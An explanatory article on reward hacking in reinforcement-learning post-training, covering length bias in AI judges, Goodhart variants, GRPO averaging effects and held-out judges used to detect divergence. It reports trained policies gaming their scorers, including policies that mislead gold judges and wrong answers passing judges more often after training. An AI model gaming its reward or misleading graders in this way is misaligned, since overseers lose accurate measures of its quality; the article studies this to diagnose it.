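# When response features that AI judges favor stop tracking quality during reinforcement learning

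## Training a language model against a judge

Developers first train a large language model on an enormous body of writing to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The resulting model can continue a sentence but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further to make it an assistant. This stage is called post-training, and it includes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scorer rates them, and the training procedure makes the high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, the scorer can be an answer key or a set of tests. Medical advice and essays have no answer key, so developers often use another AI model to score them.

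AI judges tend to favor answers that are longer, more detailed or more complete. Early in training this often does little harm, because fuller answers are often better. Later, the answers and the judge's scores can keep growing while quality stalls or falls. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a bad case. Training on medical checklists raised a small model's score on similar criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria held out from training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. An AI model applied both sets of criteria. The answers had become four times as long. Told only "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in verbose text.

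### Where the score comes from

The classic recipe begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers and the model trains to reproduce them token by token. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors for this and used roughly 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's own answers to the same prompt. Each ranking yields pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, and these pairs are called preference data.

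A reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it puts out a single number for a prompt and an answer. Training fits those numbers to the preference data, usually through the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in score into a probability of preference:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When two responses have equal scores, the reward model predicts that a labeler is equally likely to choose either, and a lead of one point raises the chance of choosing the higher-scored response to about 73%. Only the difference between scores affects the prediction, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Fitting scores to labelers' choices does not reveal why they made them. If labelers chose the longer answer more often than not, the reward model can lower its error by giving longer answers higher scores, even if the labelers chose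 them for other reasons. The scores also predict choices imperfectly. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, labelers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, and the reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside the training data about 70% of the time.

A prompted AI judge skips the preference data. The developer gives an existing language model the question, the answer and some grading instructions, and uses the number it returns. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tried this with a plain rating from 1 to 10, and compared it with a rubric: a list of weighted criteria written for one prompt. Stronger models drafted 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, working from a reference answer. The judge marks each criterion as met ($c_j = 1$) or not met ($c_j = 0$), and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

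$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. In a hypothetical rubric with one essential, two important and two optional criteria, an answer that meets only the essential one scores 0.33, while an answer that meets only the other four scores 0.67.

The judge can also read the whole rubric and return one overall rating, and this version did best in Gunjal and colleagues' tests. It beat the plain rating by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. That figure needs some caution because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the benchmark.

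### One step of training

The model under training is the policy, and the model that scores its answers is the training judge. At each step, the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, with some randomness so that answers to the same prompt differ. The judge scores every answer, and the training procedure subtracts a baseline, roughly the expected score for that prompt, to get the answer's advantage. A small change to the policy's parameters then makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more probable and the tokens of answers with a negative advantage less probable. A run repeats this for hundreds of steps or more. The procedure doesn't identify which features of an answer earned its score, so if the higher-scoring answer was both more accurate and longer, the update favors accuracy and length together.

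Two algorithms dominate the studies of this subject, and they differ mainly in the baseline. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the value model, to predict the expected score as the answer unfolds. This value model is typically about as large as the policy, which makes it expensive. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the value model and samples a group of answers to the same prompt instead. Each answer's advantage is its distance from the group's average, in standard deviations:

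$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose four answers score 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.19. Dividing each score's distance from the mean by the standard deviation gives advantages of roughly −1.1, −0.5, 0 and +1.6. (Real groups are larger, with 64 answers in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 in Gunjal and colleagues' runs.) *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that a group with equal scores contributes nothing to the update, however bad its answers are. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small gaps. If three answers score 0.50 and a slightly longer one scores 0.52, the longer one gets an advantage of +1.7, more than the 0.8 answer got in the first example. So a judge's slight preference for length can push the model toward longer answers whenever the scores would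 otherwise tie.

Both algorithms limit the size of each update by clipping: once a token's probability has moved far enough in the favored direction, moving it further brings no more credit. Most recipes add a second restraint, the KL penalty, which applies to the run as a whole. KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of a fixed reference model, normally the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning. The quantity to maximize is then

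$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy now gives an answer ten times the probability it had under the reference model, that answer costs $\beta$ times the natural logarithm of ten, about $2.3\beta$. PPO usually takes the penalty out of the reward token by token, while GRPO puts it directly into the loss. The point is to keep the policy close to the kind of answer on which the judge is still accurate. Practice varies a good deal: *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04, and the runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used no penalty by default.

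*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method, DPO, that trains the policy directly on a fixed set of preference pairs. It uses no separate reward model and samples no answers during training.

### Proxy score, gold score and bias

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", and the field's terms reflect this. The proxy score comes from the training judge, and training pushes it up. The gold score comes from the best available estimate of true quality, such as human raters or a stronger model. To track both scores over time, researchers save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, at intervals. They can then have every checkpoint answer the same prompts and score the answers both ways.

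To reduce the cost of studying this problem, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human raters with a large "gold" reward model. They used its labels on pairs of answers to train smaller "proxy" reward models, then trained policies against the proxies. The gold score first rose and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same design at a larger size, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. In the 2022 experiments, a KL penalty acted much like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved from its starting point but did not improve the gold score at any given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

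A judge-favored feature is a measurable property of an answer that tends to raise the proxy score. Length is the standard example. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a model with PPO on a question-answering dataset, and its average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. They acknowledge that length may be legitimate to optimize, since longer answers may be more informative.

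Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a compact way to write this down. The judge's score $J$ for an answer is

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $B$ is the credit the judge gives for things other than quality, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The model is exploiting the judge, or reward hacking, when average $B$ rises over training while average $r_{\text{true}}$ stays level or falls.

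The credit a judge gives for length belongs in $B$ only to the extent that it exceeds the value of the added words. Fifty words that add a needed warning, for example, also raise $r_{\text{true}}$. The definition of exploitation excludes runs in which quality and bias rise together, even though the judge's score overstates the progress. Since nobody observes $r_{\text{true}}$ directly, applying the definition to a real run requires substituting a gold score, along with any biases it has.

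### Three meanings of decoupling

Suppose someone asks, "My father is 68 and his left calf has been swollen and sore since a long flight. What should he do?" Before reinforcement learning, the policy writes about 150 words, explaining that a clot is possible, that he should have the leg examined today, and that the family should call an ambulance if he becomes short of breath. By the end of training, the answer is 600 words long. It opens with the anatomy of the veins, then covers hydration, stockings and eleven other causes of a swollen leg, and the advice to have the leg examined today comes in the fifth paragraph. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar increase in length, with answers becoming 4.1 times as long in the medical run with the weaker judge.

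The numbers below are invented too. At each checkpoint the policy answers the question sixteen times. The last column gives the correlation between length and gold score among those sixteen answers.

| Step | Average words | Proxy score | Gold score | Length–gold correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 0.40 | 0.50 | +0.4 |
| 100 | 300 | 0.55 | 0.62 | +0.2 |
| 200 | 450 | 0.66 | 0.60 | −0.1 |
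| 300 | 600 | 0.74 | 0.51 | −0.3 |

**Score divergence** occurs when the average proxy score rises while the average gold score falls. Both scores rise until step 100, where the gold score peaks, as the answer gains a useful account of what the clinic will do. After that, the proxy score keeps rising and the gold score falls. The size of the gap between them means little unless the two scales match. Scores can also diverge without the answer getting longer. If the answer had stayed at 150 words but replaced the ambulance warning with a boast such as "This advice reflects the best specialist practice," and the judge had rewarded the boast, the scores would still have diverged.

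**Feature overshoot** is the continued rise of a feature's average after the gold score has stopped rising. In the table, average length doubles from 300 to 600 words past the gold peak. This suggests that length is lowering the gold score, but does not prove it. All sixteen answers at step 300, long and short alike, may contain the false statement that an aspirin makes the examination unnecessary. The gold score would then fall while the answers grew, and cutting them back to 300 words would not help unless the cut removed that statement.

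**Decoupling**, in the strict sense, is a change in how a feature relates to quality among answers from the same checkpoint. At step 0, the sixteen answers might range from 100 to 200 words, and the longer ones are better because they have room for the warning about breathlessness. By step 300, they might range from 450 to 750 words, and the longer ones are now worse because they push the urgent advice further down.

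Within a checkpoint, the correlation between answer length and gold score can fall to zero while the average gold score is still rising for other reasons. Once every answer carries the ambulance warning, for example, a few extra words may make no difference. Conversely, when every answer contains the aspirin error, the average gold score falls as average length rises, but the longer answers at each checkpoint may still be the better ones.

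Pooling answers to different questions also distorts comparisons, because hard questions differ from easy ones in several ways at once. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the share of rubric criteria an answer met with the number of false claims it contained. Across all prompts, the two seemed unrelated or even negatively related, because hard prompts had both lower rubric scores and more errors. But when they followed each prompt separately through training, answers that met more of the rubric also tended to contain more false claims. This comparison is across checkpoints, so it cannot show whether answers that met more criteria at any single checkpoint also had more errors.

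## Why a feature tracks quality early and later stops

A feature can stop tracking quality even if the judge applies the same rule throughout training. This can happen with length, for example, if extra length stops helping the reader before it stops raising the score.

### Diminishing returns

Let $x$ be the length of an answer in hundreds of words, and suppose its quality is

$$Q = 4x - x^2$$

The first term is the value of what the words tell the reader. The second is the cost of getting through them, which grows faster than the length does. The judge measures quality correctly but adds two points for every hundred words:

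$$J = Q + 2x$$

| Words | $x$ | Quality $Q$ | Judge's score $J$ | Slope of $Q$ $(4-2x)$ | Slope of $J$ $(6-2x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3 | 5 | +2 | +4 |
| 200 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 0 | +2 |
| 300 | 3 | 3 | 9 | −2 | 0 |
| 400 | 4 | 0 | 8 | −4 | −2 |

Between 100 and 200 words, quality rises from 3 to 4 and the judge's score rises from 5 to 8. Length looks like a good guide to quality here, although two of the three points added to the judge's score come from bias. Between 200 and 300 words, the judge's score rises to 9 while quality falls back to 3.

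The slope of quality on length, $4 - 2x$, changes sign at $x = 2$. If answers from a single checkpoint have lengths spread symmetrically around an average of $x$, the best-fitting straight line through their quality against length also has a slope of exactly $4 - 2x$. Decoupling and the gold peak coincide here only because nothing except length changes during training.

Training against this judge stops lengthening answers at 300 words, where the judge's score peaks. If the judge adds $b$ points per hundred words instead of two, its score peaks at $x = 2 + b/2$, and quality there is $4 - b^2/4$. A slight bias therefore reduces quality very little. The final quality is 3.94 out of 4 with $b = 0.5$, 3 with $b = 2$, and zero with $b = 4$.

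All of this depends on the judge rewarding length itself, which is hard to establish when longer answers also say more. *One Bias After Another* (2026) avoids this problem by using grade-school math questions, because a writer can pad a solution without making it wrong. Each question comes with a concise correct answer, a verbose correct answer and an incorrect one. A reward model can take length into account and still pass the test, as long as verbosity alone does not make it rank a wrong answer above a correct one.

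### Selection on noise

Judges also make errors that have nothing to do with length. Suppose the score is quality plus a random error that averages zero, and that quality and error are independent and both follow normal distributions. The top-scoring answers will then be partly good and partly lucky. Gao and colleagues derive the expected quality of an answer with a given score:

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid J] = \bar{Q} + (J - \bar{Q})\,\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

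Here $\bar{Q}$ is average quality, and $\sigma_Q^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ are the variances of quality and error. If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be 1 point better than average, and an answer that scores 4 points above is expected to be 2 points better. Tripling the error variance cuts those gains to 0.5 and 1. But the fraction never reaches zero, so a higher score always goes with higher expected quality. Noise of this kind makes the score rise more than quality does, but it cannot make quality fall. Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall, and they concluded that either the noise had a different distribution or there was another cause.

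Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found both patterns in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models on preference data, flipping a different share of the labels for each, and used each model in turn as the gold standard, with the other nine as proxies. They then sampled many answers per prompt and kept the one the proxy scored highest, a simpler form of optimization than reinforcement learning. When the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, the gold score hardly fell as selection grew stricter, as the noise account predicts. When it was trained with 15% of its labels flipped, the gold score declined under nearly every proxy, although a model trained on corrupted labels is an odd standard of quality. The rate at which a proxy agreed with the gold model on pairs of answers did not determine which pattern appeared.

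The normal distribution matters here because it makes huge errors extremely rare. Suppose quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a judge scores it exactly except for a glitch that adds 100 points to one answer in a thousand, chosen at random. Among answers scoring above 2, most are good, and average quality is about 2.3. Among answers scoring above 4, nearly all are glitches, and average quality is about 0.1. Stricter selection has lowered average quality even though the error is independent of quality.

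*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version. If the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are not very rare, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high proxy score with no more quality than the starting model. This can happen even with a KL penalty, because the policy needs to produce extreme answers only occasionally. If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no ceiling, the quality of the best policy under the objective grows without limit as the penalty loosens. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also finds that the outcome depends on the tail of the error. It distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

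Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, the scores of the larger one, Starling 7B, followed a roughly normal curve. That suggests light-tailed error without proving it, and makes rare, extreme errors a less likely explanation for falling quality, at least in models like these. Kwa and colleagues are more doubtful of the assumption that error is independent of quality, which is probably false for real errors. It is also false in the quadratic example, where the judge's error, $2x$, and the quality of the answer both depend on length.

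### Beyond the answers the judge learned from

In a typical run, the answers in the preference data come from the starting model or something close to it. Suppose they range evenly from 50 to 150 words, and quality follows the same curve as before. The straight line $0.92 + 2x$ predicts quality over this range with an error of at most 0.17, so a reward model that learned it would do very well in testing. But at 300 words the line predicts 6.9 when the true value is 3, and at 400 words it predicts 8.9 when the true value is 0. The reward model doesn't overrate length on the data it learned from, but training a policy against it would keep favoring longer answers, because the predicted quality always rises with length.

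*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls this extremal Goodhart. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." The paper distinguishes four ways this can happen: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart is selection on noise, and they consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure. Extremal Goodhart comes in two forms. The straight line above is an example of what they call model insufficiency, in which a simple rule fits a narrow range and fails outside it. The other form is a change in regime, where the relationship itself is different beyond some point. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what its designers allowed for. In a language model, the change might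 come when the policy has no more relevant content to add at 250 words and starts repeating itself. The reward model could not have learned how repetition affects quality from shorter answers, however many were in its training data. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and adds that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behavior changes sharply and with little warning.

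Causal Goodhart arises when a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, if a reward model treats length as a sign that an answer is informative, padding raises the score without adding information. Gao and colleagues, who give this example, expect the effect in experiments to look much like that of noise. The proxy score rises more than the gold score, but the gold score need not fall. It falls only if the padding also does harm, such as making the advice harder to find.

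In the adversarial variant, a second agent with different goals exploits the measure. In the standard story, a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. Response length can grow without any such strategy, and Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to use one. They warned that their results might not carry over to models that could.

Gao and colleagues expected the extremal kind to cause most of the fall in their gold scores. This was an interpretation, and a fixed bonus for length combined with diminishing returns would produce the same rise and fall. The starting model's answers could distinguish the two explanations. A judge with a fixed bonus already overrates the longer ones, whereas a judge that extrapolates badly is accurate on the starting model's answers and goes wrong only on answers that model rarely writes. New human comparisons of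 the current policy's answers would correct bad extrapolation, but would not remove a length bonus that the human raters themselves apply.

### Correlated proxies

The idea of a correlation that holds only for the starting model's answers is also the basis of a formal definition of reward hacking. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, begin with a base policy, which for a language model is normally the policy before reinforcement learning. A score $\tilde{R}$ is a correlated proxy for the true reward $R$ if the two correlate positively over the base policy's outputs:

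$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\left[\frac{\tilde{R} - \tilde{\mu}}{\tilde{\sigma}} \cdot \frac{R - \mu}{\sigma}\right] = r > 0$$

The $\mu$ and $\sigma$ terms are the means and standard deviations of the two scores under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy ends up with less true reward than the base policy had:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] < \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[R]$$

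The first condition excludes scores that never reflected the goal. For example, training a model on the negative of the true reward would make it worse, but nobody would call that hacking a proxy. The second condition sets a threshold, so that a merely disappointing result does not count.

This threshold is lower than the one many studies use. Aouad and colleagues define overoptimization as the regime in which a higher proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward, which begins once the policy passes the peak of the true reward. In the quadratic example, a policy that started at 100 words and has reached 250 is past the peak and getting worse. But its quality is 3.75, still above the 3 it started with, so it has not hacked the judge in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense. Even at 300 words, its quality has only fallen back to 3. If the policy had started at 150 words, with a quality of 3.75, the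 same 300-word answers would count as reward hacking.

Laidlaw and colleagues study a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed, and the two are correlated under ordinary driving. The trained policy learned to block highway on-ramps with its cars, which let highway traffic move freely while everyone on the ramp waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so ordinary driving could not have shown that the correlation would fail when on-ramps are blocked. In their language-model experiment, a large reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one the proxy. The median true reward was 16.37 for the base policy, 9.16 after training with no KL penalty for moving away from that policy, and 16.81 with the best KL penalty.

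They also prove a lower bound on how much true reward improves, where $\Delta$ is the change from the base policy's average:

$$\frac{\Delta R}{\sigma} \geq \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta \tilde{R}}{\tilde{\sigma}} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The $\chi^2$ divergence is another measure of distance from the base policy. It is the average factor by which the answers the new policy writes have become more probable, minus one. Suppose the correlation $r$ is 0.6. If answers have become twice as probable on average, $\chi^2$ is 1, and a proxy gain of one standard deviation guarantees a true gain of a third of a standard deviation. If they have become five times as probable, $\chi^2$ is 4, and even a proxy gain of 1.5 standard deviations does not guarantee any true gain.

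The guarantee weakens quickly as KL divergence grows, because $\chi^2$ is always at least $e^{\text{KL}} - 1$. At a KL divergence of 10, $\chi^2$ exceeds 22,000, and the bound guarantees an improvement in quality only if the proxy score rises by almost 120 standard deviations. Quality may still improve at that distance, but a correlation measured on the starting model's answers is no longer a reason to expect it to.

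### Length growth without a judge

Answers can also grow when the scorer pays no attention to length. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, wrote longer and longer responses as training went on, and many readers took this as a sign that it was learning to reason. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that part of the growth may come from the way GRPO averages its loss. Without clipping and the KL penalty, answer $i$ contributes this much to the quantity that GRPO maximizes:

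$$A_i \cdot \frac{\rho_{i,1} + \rho_{i,2} + \dots + \rho_{i,n_i}}{n_i}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $A_i$ is its advantage, and each $\rho$ is the ratio of one token's new probability to its old one. GRPO then averages these contributions over the group. Dividing by $n_i$ gives each answer the same total weight, so a token in a long answer counts for less than a token in a short one. Take a group with two correct and two incorrect answers, scored 1 and 0. Their advantages are exactly +1 and −1, so within each answer's contribution the weights are:

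| Answer | Tokens | Advantage | Weight per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | +1 | +0.0100 |
| Correct | 400 | +1 | +0.0025 |
| Incorrect | 100 | −1 | −0.0100 |
| Incorrect | 400 | −1 | −0.0025 |

Each token of the short incorrect answer gets four times the penalty of a token in the long one. Training therefore suppresses short mistakes more strongly, and the mistakes that remain tend to be long. Among correct answers, the same division favors the short ones. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the net effect depends on how often the policy succeeds, with length pushed up when accuracy is low and down when it is high.

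Liu and colleagues tested this on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer to a math problem and 0 otherwise. Under standard GRPO, responses kept getting longer even as the reward gains slowed. Under a modified version, Dr. GRPO, they grew much less, and incorrect responses to the test problems were substantially shorter. But Dr. GRPO removes both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing by length.

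Some evidence suggests that the second matters as well. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Responses grew faster and stayed longer when training divided by the standard deviation. Training only on the negative advantages reproduced this growth, but training only on the positive ones did not. In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) found a similar split on the same kind of puzzle with a simpler method without advantages. When they trained a model only on its own correct answers, response length stayed roughly constant. When they also trained it away from its incorrect answers, the incorrect responses shortened at first and then grew substantially.

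Estimates of the effect's size vary. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* describes it as minor in GRPO, because positive and negative contributions roughly balance, and more serious in GSPO, a variant that clips whole answers instead of tokens and tends to make responses shorter. A small comparison in *R$^2$PO* (2026) also found only a modest change. After 100 steps of GRPO, the average length of answers to 100 grade-school math questions was still 212 tokens for correct answers and had risen from 281 to 295 for incorrect ones.

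Switching to PPO does not necessarily avoid the problem. The PPO formula doesn't divide by response length, but Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source implementations they examined do. DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token has the same divisor (*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, 2026). Dr. GRPO removes the normalization terms altogether, but *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that this makes the updates noisier.

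A rising length curve is therefore weak evidence that a policy is exploiting its judge. The same arithmetic applies when the score comes from a reward model or a rubric, because some answers in a group score below average unless all scores are equal. These experiments used math problems and number puzzles, so they do not show how much of the growth in a judge-scored run comes from the averaging.

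But the two causes should look different within a group of answers. A judge that favors length gives longer answers higher scores, whereas GRPO's averaging mainly lengthens the low-scoring ones. A researcher can also repeat the run, dividing by a constant instead of the response length and changing nothing else. If answers grow just as much, the averaging was not the cause. Scoring the same answer with and without padding would then show whether the judge favors length itself.

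## Held-out judges as the reference for quality

Scoring an answer with and without padding can show that a judge favors length, but not that a policy's longer answers are worse than its earlier ones. Comparing the policy's earlier and later answers requires a measure of quality that training did not optimize.

### Kinds of reference

The most direct reference is human comparison. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers compare answers from different checkpoints and converted the results into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Differences in Elo scores and in reward-model scores both predict how often people will prefer one checkpoint's answers to another's, so the two can be checked against each other. If a reward model scores a later checkpoint 2 points above an earlier one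 on every prompt, it predicts that people will prefer the later one 88% of the time. If they prefer it only 70% of the time, the real gain is about 0.85 points. In Bai and colleagues' comparison, the policies did improve, but the crowdworkers' Elo scores did not match the reward models' predictions.

Human comparison requires new labels for every checkpoint, which is slow and expensive, and raters can make mistakes. Gao and colleagues note that labelers sometimes choose an answer that only appears to match what they wanted. A rater who skims may also mistake length for thoroughness. The choice of raters matters too. On one small sample, Bai and colleagues' largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the researchers agreed with the crowdworkers, although the researchers suspected that the sample was unrepresentative.

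A gold reward model like the one in Gao and colleagues' experiments avoids the expense of human labels. Theirs had 6 billion parameters and labeled 100,000 pairs of answers to train proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Grading another checkpoint then takes only computing time. The results are also easy to interpret, because the proxy learned from the gold model's labels and any gap between their scores reflects what the proxy failed to learn. But the gold model's errors also count as quality. If it overrates long answers, the proxy will learn to do the same, and neither model's scores will reveal the mistake.

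*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a newer version of this design, in which the gold judge, the open model gpt-oss-120b, labeled training data for judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some policies trained against these judges earned high gold scores by misleading the gold judge. They also did well on Arena-Hard, an outside benchmark graded by GPT-4.1, so both references failed to detect the problem. Arena-Hard was a weaker check than it might seem because both graders are OpenAI models.

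Bai and colleagues also tried a check that needs no new labels. They split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained policies against one model and scored them with the other. They did this with policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In every case the two models' scores agreed closely at first, but the held-out model's score later fell below the training model's. With the largest reward models, the scores diverged after about 150,000 training samples. Larger reward models were more robust to this divergence than smaller ones.

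A simple decomposition shows what this test can detect:

$$\text{training score} = Q + S + e_1 \qquad \text{test score} = Q + S + e_2$$

Here $Q$ is quality, $S$ is credit that both models learned to give because the crowdworkers' choices rewarded it in both halves, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are errors specific to each model. Training favors answers with a high $e_1$ but does not specifically favor a high $e_2$, so the scores separate. The shared term $S$ cancels out of the gap. If crowdworkers like long answers, $S$ grows as answers get longer, and both scores can rise while quality falls. A gap is therefore evidence of exploitation, but agreement is weak evidence that none has occurred. Bai and colleagues call the experiments "not conclusive" for this reason. The test also leaves each reward model with only half the data to learn from.

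Studies of rubric-based training usually measure quality with a stronger judge from another developer. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained against GPT-4o-mini and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the policy every 20 steps. Claude cost 20 times as much per input token and 25 times as much per output token, which is affordable for occasional evaluation but not for scoring 16 answers to every prompt at every step. Because both judges mark the same criteria, the researchers could count overclaims, the criteria that the training judge marks as met and the held-out judge rejects. This count misses faults that the rubric doesn't mention and mistakes that both judges make.

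Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as a panel of judges. They called a newly earned credit incorrect only if all three models rejected it. This rule prevents a single outlier judge from marking a credit incorrect, and it makes the count of incorrect credits conservative. It also requires three frontier models to grade every checkpoint.

The same three models also compared answers without seeing the rubric, rating five qualities and then the answer as a whole. A judge without a rubric can notice faults that no criterion covers. In one run, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers when it used the rubric and the starting model's when it didn't. But the instructions for judging without the rubric favor concise answers. They reserve the top mark for conciseness for answers in which "every sentence earns its place", and tell judges to score a long list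 with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. These instructions are reasonable for medical advice, but they partly account for the result.

An outside benchmark has its own questions and criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues tested their medical checkpoints on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers against physicians' criteria. The training data could not have shaped those criteria, but the grader was still a language model. A benchmark can also favor the same features as the training rubric. By Mahmoud and colleagues' classification, 76% of HealthBench's weight rewards an answer for containing something, compared with 90% in the training rubrics, so longer answers have more chances to earn that credit in both.

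### The constant-bias argument

All of these references have biases, so a falling gold curve might reflect the judge instead of the policy. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias cannot produce such a fall. If the gold judge adds the same amount $b$ to average quality at every checkpoint, the bias drops out of any comparison between two of them:

$$G_2 - G_1 = (Q_2 + b) - (Q_1 + b) = Q_2 - Q_1$$

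For this reason they look only at whether the curves for proxy and gold scores diverge, not at the size of the gap between them.

The algebra is correct if the judge's average bias stays the same throughout training. But if the judge has a fixed preference about length, its average bias changes as responses get longer or shorter. In the earlier quadratic example, quality was $4x - x^2$, with $x$ the length in hundreds of words, and it peaked at 200 words. A gold judge that subtracts one point per hundred words gives $3x - x^2$, which peaks at 150. Between 150 and 200 words, this judge's score falls while both quality and the training judge's score rise, which the argument rules out. A gold judge that adds one point per hundred words gives $5x - x^2$, which peaks at 250, so it misses the decline in quality between 200 and 250 words.

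The argument does better with judges that simply accept or reject. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, writes the share of answers a judge accepts as

$$p = a \cdot \text{TPR} + (1 - a) \cdot \text{FPR}$$

where $a$ is the share of answers that are correct, TPR is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and FPR is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Suppose these rates are 0.9 and 0.2. If accuracy rises from 30% to 60%, the judge's pass rate rises from 41% to 62%. The bias shrinks from 11 points to 2, so it is not constant, but the curve still moves in the right direction. With fixed error rates, and a judge that accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, the pass rate can fall only if accuracy does.

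Those rates can change greatly during training. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on grade-school math against judges that could not see the answer key, then used the key to count the judges' mistakes. A 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 16% of the smallest policy's wrong answers at the start and 47% during steps 101–150. For a 3-billion-parameter judge, the figure rose from 27% to 86%. The judges were frozen, so the rates rose because the kind of wrong answer they had to grade changed.

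These were the training judges, so the policy was rewarded for exploiting their mistakes. Zhou's experiment shows that the change can extend to judges not used in training. Zhou trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on its own verdicts about its math answers, and its true accuracy stayed near 20%. Other models then graded the answers from before and after training. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the rates Zhou reports.

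| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | All answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% → 57% | 75% → 65% | 54% → 58% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% → 92% | 97% → 97% | 81% → 93% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% → 77% | 95% → 93% | 65% → 80% |
| Qwen, Llama and Gemma, unanimous | 44% → 55% | 75% → 64% | 50% → 57% |

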